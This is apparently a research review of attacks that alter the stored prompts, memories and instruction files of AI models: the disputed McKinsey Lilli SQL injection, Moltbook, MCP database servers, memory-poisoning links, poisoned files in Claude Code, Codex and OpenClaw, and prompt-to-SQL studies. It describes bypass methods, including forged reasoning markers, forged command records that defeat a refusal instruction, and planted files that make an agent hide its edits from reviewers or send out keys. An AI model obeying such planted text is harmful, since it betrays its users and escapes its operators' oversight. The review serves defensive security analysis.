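The vulnerable endpoint normally inserted a row into a table of searches. An attacker who controls the field names in an INSERT command can alter the command, and may be able to make it reveal data from other tables. To change a prompt record, the attacker must also get the database to run an UPDATE on a different table.

One obstacle is that some interfaces between an application and its database accept only one command at a time, which blocks the simplest way to add an UPDATE, appending it as a second command. PostgreSQL, for example, accepts several commands in its simple protocol but only one in each parse step of its extended protocol. Lilli's use of parameterised values doesn't show which kind of interface it had, because some client libraries insert the values safely on the application's side and then send the finished text through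 the simple protocol. CodeWall names neither the database product nor the library.

The other obstacle is the database role. Saving a search requires permission to insert rows in one table, and if the endpoint's role had only that permission, any attempt to update a prompt would have failed. CodeWall's description suggests that the role was broader, since the agent apparently learned about chat messages, user accounts and workspaces through it, but permission to read a table doesn't include permission to change it. Many applications use a single role with wide rights, so Lilli's may well have been able to update the prompt table too.

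CodeWall could have produced better evidence without touching a live prompt. Many databases let an account look up its own permissions, so a harmless query might have shown whether the account could update the prompt table. McKinsey could also have agreed to a trial change on a copy of the system. CodeWall may have made such a check, since it asserts "full read and write access to the entire production database", but it published no result that an outsider could examine.

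On the available evidence, which is CodeWall's description and McKinsey's confirmation of an unspecified vulnerability, hostile input reached a command that writes to the database. That input could plausibly have changed the prompt record too, but this has not been demonstrated. Whether a changed record would change Lilli's behaviour is untested, as nobody has reported asking Lilli the same questions before and after an edit.

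### The claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace

CodeWall argues that an altered prompt would be harder to notice than a compromised server because the assistant would start to answer differently without any change to program files or any unusual process running. The company concludes that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Infobae and The Decoder both repeated this claim but limited it to traditional logs or traces.

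Kiledjian calls CodeWall's claim about logs too absolute, because the traces an attack leaves depend on whether the operator logs database changes, keeps old versions of its configuration and watches for anomalies. An attack through a web endpoint could also leave a request in the server's log. The agent's failed attempts produced database errors, which many systems record. CodeWall has a point about tools that watch only files and processes, but its claim is overstated for databases in general, and it is a guess about Lilli because CodeWall presents no information about what McKinsey logged.

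### Permission to test, and McKinsey's part in the post

McKinsey accepts reports of security flaws through HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies. Price told The Stack that he had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which in CodeWall's view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". He also said he had reported the flaw immediately and requested safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher who acts in good faith.

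Kiledjian replies that a disclosure policy doesn't give blanket permission to explore a production database, and that no public source confirms that Lilli was within the programme's scope. DHInsights updated its article on 16 April to describe the attack as part of that programme, but it also says the programme covers "designated" McKinsey systems and doesn't show that Lilli was one of them. A request for safe harbour made after the test doesn't settle the matter either. The dispute has little bearing on whether the flaw existed, but it may explain why a careful tester would have avoided changing a prompt.

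Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to remove false statements, which makes the post somewhat more credible than an unreviewed one. How much more is unclear, because the account comes from Price alone and neither side has published the amendments. McKinsey might have corrected sensitive details and left in CodeWall's hypothetical about rewritten prompts without endorsing it.

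### A new kind of asset or an ordinary security failure

CodeWall calls AI prompts "the new Crown Jewel assets". It argues that organisations have spent decades protecting code and servers, but few take the same care with the instructions that shape an assistant's answers. It says an attacker with write access to Lilli's prompts could make subtle changes that distort financial models or strategic advice. The attacker could also tell Lilli to slip confidential information into text that consultants paste into client documents, or remove guardrails, after which Lilli might follow hostile instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Only this last scenario involves prompt injection, and it is a hypothetical consequence of the break-in.

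D'Angelo classifies the event as an application-security incident that reached an AI system. Public documentation, missing logins, unsafe SQL and weak checks on individual records are familiar problems in web software. In his view, AI changed the "blast radius", or how far the damage could spread. A write to the database might alter a prompt, an edit to retrieval settings might change which documents the assistant finds, and a permissions flaw might put one employee's history into another's answer. None of these requires tricking the model, because the surrounding system supplies the altered material.

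Kiledjian likewise calls the attack path "textbook web and API security", not a new class of AI exploit. CodeWall doesn't claim that the technique was new either, and calls SQL injection "one of the oldest bug classes in the book". Kiledjian also advises companies to treat prompts and configurations as a "crown-jewel asset", which is CodeWall's phrase. Kiledjian and CodeWall disagree about how much CodeWall proved, and Kiledjian regards the label "AI platform hack" as marketing.

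Simon Willison, a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, called the break-in "a run-of-the-mill SQL injection" in the Hacker News thread. He said he was a little disappointed, because he had hoped for a prominent prompt injection case that would make people take that threat seriously. Another commenter blamed the breach on language model inputs being impossible to clean, and a third pointed out that the hostile input had gone to a search endpoint, not to a model. A filter that looks for instructions addressed to a model would probably have missed a hostile field name, but checking the field names would have fixed this flaw.

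The possible damage is a stronger argument for novelty, but it is easy to exaggerate. Rai told The Stack that traditional security frameworks don't have a category for silent changes to an assistant's reasoning, but Biba's integrity model covered improper changes to trusted data in 1977. Ordinary business software also has database rows that control its behaviour. For example, someone who alters a supplier's bank account number can redirect payments without touching the code. A system prompt differs mainly in how much it affects, since one sentence can influence answers on many subjects, while a changed account number affects one kind of transaction. The changed number is also discovered when the supplier complains, whereas a consultant may have no correct answer to compare the assistant's with.

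CodeWall and D'Angelo both have a commercial interest in how readers interpret the case. CodeWall ended its post by inviting companies to join an early trial of its automated testing service. Within five weeks, according to CodeWall's index, it had published similar accounts of attacks on an AI recruitment firm and on McKinsey's competitors BCG and Bain. CodeWall benefits if readers regard prompts as a new and badly defended target. D'Angelo co-founded promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, and is its chief technology officer, so his company also benefits if readers decide that their assistants need an audit. However, his argument relies on known types of software flaw, so readers can assess it without trusting promptfoo, whereas CodeWall's central claims depend on evidence that only CodeWall and McKinsey have seen.

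A later test supports the view that ordinary flaws can expose an assistant's instructions. After the Lilli news, a team at the consultancy Security Research Labs examined the public AI assistant of another large organisation, which they do not name. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, reports that the assistant's web software was running in debug mode, a setting that shows developers detailed error pages. One malformed request produced a page containing the full system prompt and the administrator's username and password.

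The team logged in with that password and found that they could change the assistant's personas, model parameters and behavioural settings. They used neither SQL injection nor prompt injection. Security Research Labs sells this kind of testing and gives readers no way to verify the case, but its evidence of write access is more direct than CodeWall's in that the team had reached an administration page meant for making such changes. Rehme and colleagues do not report saving any changes, and the organisation has since fixed the flaws.

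## Other reported cases: agent databases, memories and instruction files

CodeWall did not report changing any of Lilli's stored text. In other cases, researchers did change text that an AI agent later read, and some recorded how the agent then behaved. They usually changed something other than a system prompt, such as a forum post or a note in an assistant's memory. The cases closest to rewriting a stored system prompt involve instruction files, which some agents load into their system prompts at the start of each conversation.

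### Posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. Its founder said he hadn't written any of its code and had left that to AI. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined the site at the end of January 2026 and described what they found in *Hacking Moltbook*.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL databases that lets web pages query a database directly. Every visitor's browser receives a key for these queries. This is normally safe, because the key only identifies the project, and rules called row-level security decide which rows its holder may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. According to Wiz, anyone with the key could read and write every table.

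Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. At 23:29 Moltbook secured the tables that held the agents' login keys and their owners' email addresses, and at 00:13 it secured the private messages. At 00:31 Wiz found that anyone could still edit public posts. To prove it, the researchers replaced the title and text of a live post with a notice of a responsible disclosure test. Moltbook blocked writes at 00:44, which also stopped the researchers from restoring the original post.

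Outsiders could therefore edit posts for 75 minutes after the first fix. Moltbook had started by securing the tables that held secrets. Posts were public, but they still needed protection from changes. Biba's integrity rules address such changes, which secrecy rules don't cover.

The test edit shows that an outsider could write to the database. It didn't require SQL injection, because the database accepted an ordinary request that it should have refused. The leaked login keys offered another way to write, since anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Securing the table doesn't cancel copied keys, and Wiz does not say whether Moltbook replaced them.

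Text planted in a Moltbook post, however, would be a stored prompt injection, because the post is not a prompt record. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, warns that potentially millions of agents could act on such instructions. Wiz did not report testing this, but Zenity Labs, another team of security researchers, says in *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* that agents have already attacked one another through Moltbook. The number of agents at risk is uncertain. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz traced them to about 17,000 human owners and found that a simple script could register any number of agents.

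### Two database tools for agents

Trend Micro, another security company, describes how SQL injection could plant a similar instruction through a flaw in an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to a model using the Model Context Protocol standard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published several such servers as examples for developers. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that the example server for SQLite, a small database engine, pasted user input directly into SQL commands.

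In Trend Micro's example, a company's customers submit support tickets through a web form. An attacker submits a ticket that ends the intended command early and creates a second ticket containing instructions for a language model. The attacker sets the second ticket's status to "open", so it skips a check that screens pending tickets for prompt injection. When an AI agent later sorts the open tickets, it may follow the planted instructions and email customer data to the attacker.

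An ordinary customer could also write a ticket addressed to a model, but couldn't choose its status. SQL injection lets the attacker set the status, which helps get the prompt injection past a check. Trend Micro presents this attack as an illustration, and doesn't report that anyone has used it or measure how often an agent obeys the planted ticket.

The example changes a ticket, not a system prompt. If an operator kept system prompts in the same SQLite file, an attacker might be able to use the flaw to change them too. SQLite has no user accounts, so the operator couldn't protect the prompt table by giving the tool a more limited database role, as they could in PostgreSQL. Keeping the prompts in a separate file that the tool can't open would be safer.

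Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and the flaw was therefore "out of scope". Developers had copied the project more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on 29 May. Trend Micro acknowledges that the code was clearly labelled as unsuitable for production. Many people copy a project without running it, so the number of copies doesn't establish Trend Micro's conclusion that the flaw now exists in thousands of agents.

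No official patch is planned, so Trend Micro advises developers to repair their own copies by using placeholders, checking table names against a list and blocking multiple commands. Trend Micro's sample patch still accepts the whole SQL command from whoever calls the tool, so the placeholders offer little protection if a model writes that command.

Anthropic's example server for PostgreSQL was meant to avoid this danger by blocking all writes. It ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which PostgreSQL refuses any change to the data. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how to get around this restriction. The server passed the query to a function that accepts several commands in one string, so a query could end the transaction and then change whatever the database account had permission to change. In Datadog's demonstration, the query deleted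 every table.

In Datadog's example, a chatbot user claims to be preparing a database migration and asks for the hostile query, which the agent passes to the tool. Datadog points out that a conventional application would never run arbitrary SQL from a user, but agents often need such open-ended tools. The read-only mode would not have protected a prompt table that the account could update. Datadog did not test this, but its demonstration leaves little doubt that the same attack would work.

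Datadog recommends an account with restricted permissions, which prevents unauthorised writes even after the transaction ends. Even with such an account, one user could make other users' queries fail by setting the query time limit to one millisecond, because the server reused database connections. That would disrupt the assistant but not alter its instructions.

A researcher first reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy, released a repaired version on 9 April. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May, the day it archived the project, but did not fix the packaged version that most people install. In August developers were still downloading that package about 21,000 times a week. The patch sends each query as a prepared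 statement, which can contain only one command, and closes the connection afterwards.

### Memories that outlast a conversation

Many assistants save notes about a user and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant advertisements in these notes. These companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

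These links do not fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection. The company writes the text, but the user sends it, and the assistant receives it as the user's own message. The assistant may have no way to detect that the user never read the second half. A defence that trains the model to treat web pages as untrusted would therefore do little against these links.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, though the report's introduction says "over 50" prompts. The companies came from 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. Some later accounts got the count wrong. For example, the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, refers to more than 50 companies.

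Microsoft says every case involved a real business, not a criminal group. It traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package marketed as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

These counts measure only attempts, because a link in an email doesn't show whether the assistant saved the instruction or later favoured the company. Microsoft demonstrates the saving step with a fictional website, which then appears in an assistant's list of memories. Its example of possible harm, in which a finance chief signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical. Microsoft also reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

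To measure the harm, researchers would have to plant a memory in one conversation and then question the assistant in another. *Your Agent, Their Asset* uses a two-phase test like this, which distinguishes a lasting change from a model following instructions in its current conversation. Microsoft's protections for Copilot include filters for known injection patterns and a page where users can view and delete saved memories, though the page helps only users who think to check it.

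HiddenLayer, an AI security company, gave a stronger demonstration of a changed memory. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can browse the web, send messages and run commands. An indirect injection made the agent alter its stored memories, and it then wrote only in capital letters in all its chats. The effect was harmless but easy to see, so it is good evidence that the saved text changed the agent's behaviour.

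### Instruction files as prompt records

A memory affects behaviour more directly if the application copies it into the system prompt. Several agents do this with plain text files on the user's computer, some containing memories and others containing standing instructions. Such a file fully qualifies as a prompt record, but it is usually used by one person or for one project, so changing it affects far fewer people than changing a platform's database.

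Cisco tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which at the time loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into its system prompt. The attack begins when a user asks the assistant to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The assistant offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. One package then runs a script that overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. The script also changes the assistant's settings to send attacker-controlled text with each later prompt, and ensures that the memory feature is on whenever the user starts the program.

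Cisco first planted an instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and the assistant always complied. An unaltered assistant would be very unlikely to do that by chance, so the change to the files clearly changed the answers. Cisco then planted bad security advice. When asked where to store a secret key, the assistant recommended putting it in the shared source code and gave no warning. This result is more worrying, but the test was less rigorous because Cisco compared the answer with what it would expect from an unaltered assistant, not with an actual reply from one.

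After Cisco's report, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user and any script running with the user's permissions, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls the change the right fix for the attack path his team found, but asks how many other tools still treat stored notes as trustworthy.

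NVIDIA's AI Red Team found a similar weakness in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which reads project instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. A malicious software library could detect that it was running inside Codex and write its own version of the file. In the team's demonstration, the file contained instructions to insert a five-minute delay into programs and to omit the change from the summary that human reviewers read. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library.

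In both cases the attacker's code was already running on the victim's computer, and no prompt injection was needed to get it there. Such code could steal files or install other malware without using the agent, which supports the companies' view. But the companies may underestimate how long the damage lasts. Someone who deletes the malicious package may not think to check the instruction files, and the agent would keep following them. The agent could also insert flaws into code that the user then shares with people who never installed the package.

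### Haiou and an attacker's own agent

Both of those attacks were researchers' demonstrations, but Haiou is a product that somebody built and distributed. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) reports that Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, discovered it. Haiou is a bundle of files for jailbreaking Codex, that is, getting it to ignore its built-in restrictions. It also changes Codex's global instructions so that an ordinary greeting triggers an advertisement for a third-party AI gateway, a service that passes requests on to AI models.

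Drimel calls this "prompt adware". Like older adware, the advertisement came inside something people wanted for another reason. Users evidently installed the bundle themselves, presumably for its jailbreak, which uses prompt-injection techniques against Codex's restrictions. The advertisement therefore did not get in through prompt injection in the sense of a stranger's text misleading an agent.

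Haiou reaches a prompt record and changes behaviour, apparently for commercial gain. Drimel gives no number of installations, so it isn't clear how many people saw the advertisement. Check Point found no sign that the gateway is malicious and did not see Haiou steal any data. The bundle's developer had apparently also experimented with Claude Code, but in Check Point's test the assistant recognised the attempted injection and refused to follow it. That refusal suggests that a model can sometimes resist a hostile instruction file, though Cisco's results with the same assistant show that it doesn't always.

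OpenAI had no single flaw to patch. El Comercio's *‘Prompt Adware’, la nueva amenaza de seguridad empresarial* reports that Check Point advises companies to review the instruction files their agents load and monitor them for changes.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* describes a real intrusion that also involved an instruction file. An attacker used Claude Code to break into computers, including a civil registry server. At first Claude refused requests that it recognised as attacks. The attacker then pasted a long guide to security testing into CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, and Claude followed the guide's rules in later sessions without a new jailbreak.

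Here the attacker changed the instructions of his own agent, so nobody's prompt record was compromised. The case is still relevant to whether changing a record changes behaviour, because the agent refused requests before the edit and cooperated after it. The attacker may have worded his requests differently after the edit, so the file may not fully explain the change. But with the file in place, he did not have to repeat the jailbreak.

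### Injected text that changed an agent's instructions

McCauley and colleagues demonstrated an instruction-file case that, unlike the previous ones, began with an outsider's text misleading a model. OpenClaw builds its system prompt anew for each new chat, partly from text files that the agent can edit. The researchers hid an injection in a web page and asked the agent to summarise the page. The injected text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses for the model's own reasoning, much like the imitation of trusted roles that Ye and colleagues studied.

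The agent ran a command from the page without asking for approval. The command fetched a script, which added instructions to one of the files in the system prompt. From then on the agent contacted the researchers' server every 30 minutes, or whenever its user greeted it, and carried out any tasks it found there. In one test it sent the researchers the stored keys and tokens that gave it access to AI providers and messaging apps.

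This is the closest published case to the full sequence. Text from an outsider caused a write to part of the system prompt, and new conversations then followed the altered instructions. The model launched a script that edited the file, rather than editing it directly. The effect on the user is the same, but a rule that blocked only the agent's own file-editing tool would not have prevented the change.

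The demonstration is also limited because the researchers attacked an agent they had set up themselves, and they report neither a success rate nor the model they used. OpenClaw allowed commands without approval by default, and an altered file affected only one user. McCauley and colleagues recommend putting a hard barrier between the agent and its instructions and requiring the user to approve any change.

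Zenity Labs reached a similar result in a different way. An employee's agent reads a document with an injection buried below ordinary business text. The injection makes the agent add a chat channel that belongs to the attacker, who can then give the agent orders as if he were its owner. The injection itself doesn't change the instruction files.

The attacker uses this channel to have the agent rewrite SOUL.md, a file that sets OpenClaw's identity and limits and is included in every interaction. The attacker also has the agent create a scheduled task on the computer that updates the file every two minutes. If a user restored the old text, the task would undo the correction within two minutes. Zenity Labs notes that the attack exploits no software bug, since OpenClaw is meant to be able to do all of these things.

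MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, reviewed the HiddenLayer attack and other OpenClaw cases. MITRE (2026) rates poisoning the agent's memory and modifying its configuration as "demonstrated". It gives the higher rating, "realized", to other techniques, such as malicious add-ons and data theft through the agent's tools. A day later, Microsoft published its report on memory links, with evidence of real attempts against other assistants.

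According to PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Flaws Let Prompt Injections Hijack Agent Configs (CVE-2026-35650)*, OpenClaw version 2026.4.20 has since fixed flaws that let injected model output rewrite security settings and plugin permissions. The settings PointGuard AI names don't include the instruction files, so the fix may not stop the HiddenLayer and Zenity attacks.

### The search for a platform-wide case

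Two web searches found no public case in which prompt injection changed a platform-wide prompt record. Two searches are too few to rule one out, and an operator might never disclose such an attack. The known cases don't fit this description, for different reasons.

| Case | How the hostile text got in | What changed | Whose later conversations it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | A request with a public key, without any injection | One public post | Those of any agent that read the post |
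| SQLite server | SQL injection through a support ticket | A ticket, in an illustration | Those of the agent that sorts the tickets |
| "Summarize with AI" links | A prompt that the user sends by clicking | One assistant's memory, in a demonstration | That user's |
| Claude Code | A package's installation script | Memory files in the system prompt | That user's, in every project |
| Haiou | A bundle that the user installs | Codex's global instructions | That user's |
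| OpenClaw (HiddenLayer) | A web page that the agent summarises | A file in the system prompt | That user's |

The OpenClaw attack combined prompt injection with a changed prompt record, but affected only one person. The Moltbook flaw involved neither, though its reach was much wider. For an attack like the one on OpenClaw to affect many users, the assistant would have to read strangers' text and be able to update a record those users share. A personal agent such as OpenClaw edits its own files because its makers wanted it to adapt to its owner. A company's customer-service assistant does not need to do this, which may be why nobody has reported a platform-wide case.

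Platforms can still expose shared prompts through ordinary mistakes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2919* (2026) records a flaw in AgentOS, part of the PraisonAI framework for building agents. Anyone who could reach the service could read the first 100 characters of each agent's instructions without logging in. The entry lists no effect on integrity, as with Open WebUI, so the flaw is not evidence of write access.

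### How common the flaw is, and which attacks went unnoticed

These cases are not a reliable basis for estimating how many platforms have writable prompt records, because the researchers didn't choose their targets at random. Moltbook and OpenClaw were attracting worldwide attention when security companies examined them, and a flaw in an obscure product would have received less publicity. Most of those who found the flaws sell security products or services and have little reason to publish an investigation that found nothing.

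The large numbers in the reports don't give a rate either. One automated system may download the same package many times a week, so 21,000 downloads could represent far fewer working installations. McCauley and colleagues found more than 17,000 OpenClaw control points reachable from the internet, about a third of them running versions older than an important security patch. That measures exposure to one particular attack, and none of these figures counts altered instructions. Microsoft doesn't say how many emails or links it examined to find its 50 prompts, so even the frequency of attempts is unknown.

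A useful estimate would require an audit of a fairly large random sample of platforms, with their operators' permission. If 3 per cent of platforms had a prompt record that outsiders could change, an auditor who tested 100 randomly chosen platforms would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of finding no such record.

Attacks that nobody noticed are even harder to count. Most of the changes in these reports were easy to spot. Wiz labelled its edit as a test, Cisco's assistant opened every reply with a strange phrase, and Haiou answered a greeting with an advertisement. A planted sentence that made an assistant slightly favour one supplier would give no such sign. In its demonstration, NVIDIA also told the agent to conceal what it had done.

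Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered Moltbook's missing rules independently of Wiz, so other people could have found the flaw too. Wiz says the exposure raises questions about the integrity of everything on the site during that period, and it doesn't report any check of old posts for edits. Without a log of changes or an earlier copy of the text, an operator who repairs the flaw can't tell whether somebody had already used it.

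## Experiments that turn a prompt into a database write

Hostile text can also reach a database through an application that uses a model to turn users' questions into SQL. Since 2023, researchers have used this route to delete tables and change other people's records in test applications. Most of the models they used are now old, and the main experiments did not try to change a stored system prompt.

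### From a question to a query

A group at the University of Lisbon named the attack prompt-to-SQL injection. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, studied it in LangChain, which answers a question in three steps:

1. LangChain fills a template with the names of the tables and columns and the user's question. The template tells the model to act as a PostgreSQL expert and complete a form with fields for the query, its result and the answer.
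2. The model writes the query. LangChain cuts it off before the result field, because the model would otherwise invent a result.
3. LangChain runs the query and adds the real result to the text, and the model writes the answer.

LangChain offers this in two forms. A "chain" runs one query per question, while an "agent" may run several.

The database checks each query against the permissions of the application's role, not those of the customer asking the question, so the assistant can become a confused deputy. In the researchers' sample code, the application logs in as "postgres", the usual name of PostgreSQL's administrator account.

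### The attacks on a job board

Pedro and colleagues built a small job board with one table for users and one for job postings. Its chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and used a database role that could run any command on any table. The attacker could type into the chatbot or submit a posting. He did not know the table names at first but could get them by asking the chatbot, because LangChain did not stop the model from revealing them.

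In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, a paper for the software-engineering conference ICSE, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) repeated the attacks and added tests of existing applications. Both versions of the study report the same success rates on the job board.

| Attack | How it arrived | Did the model's SQL change data? | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the users table | Typed | Yes | 100% | 100% |
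| Change a user's phone number | Typed | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| List every user's details | Typed | No | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the users table despite an instruction against changes | Typed | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite an instruction against it | Typed | No | 100% | 100% |
| Make the chatbot deny that there are any jobs | Planted in a posting | No | 100% | 60% |
| Replace another user's email address | Planted in a posting | Yes | Not possible | 100% |

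The researchers ran each attack 30 times for the first version and 20 times for the second. They had already refined the wording of each prompt until it worked, and had set the model to vary its output as little as possible. A success rate of 100 per cent therefore means that a prompt already known to work kept working, not that every attempt at such an attack would succeed.

They also count the false answer about jobs as a violation that writes to the database. But the only write was the attacker's own job posting, which the site allowed him to submit through its form. The model then ran an ordinary search and gave a wrong answer, so this attack is a stored prompt injection that made no unauthorised change to a record.

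### Why an instruction against changes failed

LangChain's standard template did not forbid changes to the database, so the attacker could ask for one directly. Pedro and colleagues then added instructions to the template never to delete or update anything, and to write "REFUSE" in the query field if a user asked for a change. When they told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and delete the users table, it wrote "REFUSE".

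A longer request bypassed the instruction. It began with a claim that the model had special permission for debugging. A forged record of the same command running successfully followed, formatted with the template's own fields, and then the original request was repeated word for word. The model continued the pattern by writing the command, and LangChain executed it.

The researchers conclude that the surrounding text, which included both the instruction and the forged record, strongly influences what the model writes. No separate program checked the finished query against the instruction. Pedro and colleagues know of no way to word such an instruction so that it provably withstands every input.

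An instruction to protect other users' data also failed. When asked for user 2's email address, the model added a condition limiting the search to the logged-in user, and the database returned nothing. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model left out the condition.

### A planted posting that changed an email address

The last attack in the table is the most relevant to prompt records, because the attacker took no part in the conversation where the change happened. Instead, the attacker submitted a job posting that imitated the agent's working notes. The text made it look as if the agent had finished answering and had been given a new task, which was to replace a named user's email address and then return to the original question.

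Another user later asked for the descriptions of all job postings. The agent searched the job postings, read the planted text and ran an UPDATE on the users table. It then searched again and gave a normal list of jobs without the attacker's posting, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. The attacker could then request a password reset for the victim's account. A chain could not carry out this attack because it stops after one query.

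### Other models and existing applications

Pedro and colleagues repeated the four attacks on restricted templates with seven models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Two smaller open models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to work as agents. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the planted posting changed the email address, but the model then mentioned the change in its answer or kept repeating the update. The researchers call these attacks partly successful, although the database was changed.

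GPT-4 was the most resistant model and required more elaborate prompts. The 2023 version reports that the email attack could not be reproduced on GPT-4, but the 2025 version reports that it worked. The first team's failure to attack a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

For the 2025 version, the group hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, which they ran on their own machines. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of attack, application and model that the researchers considered applicable, including all eight direct attempts to make a forbidden change and five of the six attempts to make one through planted text.

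The researchers chose popular projects, so the five applications are not a random sample, and two come from the same code repository. Dataherald's code blocked all writes, so attacks that needed a write were impossible. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, which ruled out the multi-step attack but not a direct change.

The group also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write attack prompts. It succeeded in 11 of the 23 combinations, with up to 40 attempts at each. It did much better against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4, and better with direct attacks than with planted ones. An attacker without the analysts' skill could therefore automate some of the work, at least against GPT-3.5.

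### Four defences and their costs

The 2023 and 2025 versions of the study each propose four defences, three of which are the same. The fourth in the 2023 version is a read-only database role for the chatbot. The 2025 version replaces this with a program that checks each query, because the researchers wanted defences that could be built as extensions to LangChain, and a developer has to set up a role in the database itself.

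| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role for the chatbot (2023) | All four that changed data | Negligible delay |
| Query checking, which lets through only SELECT commands (2025) | All four that changed data | 0.7 milliseconds per query |
| Query rewriting, which narrows a search to the user's own rows | Both that read other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds per query |
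| Preloading, which puts the user's own data in the prompt | Both that read other users' data | 0.7 milliseconds in the 2023 version, and a longer prompt |
| LLM guard, a second model that inspects query results | Both planted in postings | About 0.4 seconds per check |

The defences in the first two rows matter most for a prompt record. Neither depends on recognising hostile wording, but a checking program has to anticipate every form a write can take. In PostgreSQL, for example, a SELECT can call a stored function that changes data. A program that looks only for the word SELECT would let it through, whereas the database would normally refuse the change if the role had no right to make it.

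The LLM guard reads the results of a query after the database has run it, so it can stop the email attack by detecting the planted text after the first search and before the update. But it can't stop a direct request to delete a table, because the database has already deleted the table by the time the guard reads the result.

The best version of the guard detected 99.55 per cent of 1,120 planted prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But the analysts wrote the original prompts to fool the chatbot, and a model produced the rest by rewording them. An attacker who knew about the guard could write text to fool it too. The researchers acknowledge this as the guard's main weakness.

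The delay the guard adds is also uncertain. In the 2023 test, on an online bookshop with about two million reviews, the guard made answers 8 to 20 per cent slower. The 2025 version gives 0.43 seconds per check, but its total of 64.15 seconds for 60 prompts works out at 1.07 seconds each; either delay is tolerable in a chatbot.

### Pandora's restricted tables and planted emails

Trend Micro tested a similar design but focused more on data theft. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes Pandora, an assistant built for the test on a sample database called Chinook. Pandora uses one prompt to classify the user's question, another to turn it into SQL, and a third to summarise the result. The first two prompts include instructions to keep customers out of certain tables.

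A direct request for employee records failed. The attacker then supplied several made-up questions and answers that linked his name to the restricted tables, and repeated the claim that all the data contained his name. The model treated the tables as his and wrote the query. As on the job board, made-up examples led the model to break a written rule, but this attack only read data.

In Park's stored prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a field that a customer fills in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. When a customer-service employee asks for that customer's purchases, the query result includes the planted text, which enters the prompt that asks the model for a summary. The model instead writes a fake security notice with a link to a malicious site and emails it to staff. The attack needs an assistant that can send email, but no permission to change the database.

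Park also describes poisoning a cache that reuses earlier answers for requests with similar titles. An attacker submits an entry with hostile content under a title that users are likely to ask about. The service saves the entry as part of its normal work, so the attacker needs no unauthorised write. Users who ask about similar titles then receive the hostile content. Park's three demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but they do not measure how often the attacks succeed.

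### A taxonomy of web attacks that pass through a model

A model might also write commands other than SQL for an attacker. In August 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian listed eight familiar web attacks that can pass through an application containing a language model. They based five on published cases and constructed the other three by analogy.

| Attack | What the hostile input finally reaches | Basis |
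|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database | Published case |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's browser, which runs it as code | Published case |
| Template injection | The program that fills in page templates on the server | Published case |
| Command injection | The server's operating system | Published case |
| Insecure direct object reference | A record lookup that doesn't check who is asking | Published case |
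| Cross-site request forgery | An agent's memory | Constructed |
| XML external entity injection | A program that reads XML files | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | A tool that fetches web addresses | Constructed, then tested |

They argue that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. An operator who secures only the database could therefore miss other routes to a prompt. For example, template injection and command injection can let an attacker run commands on the server, which might edit a prompt stored in a file.

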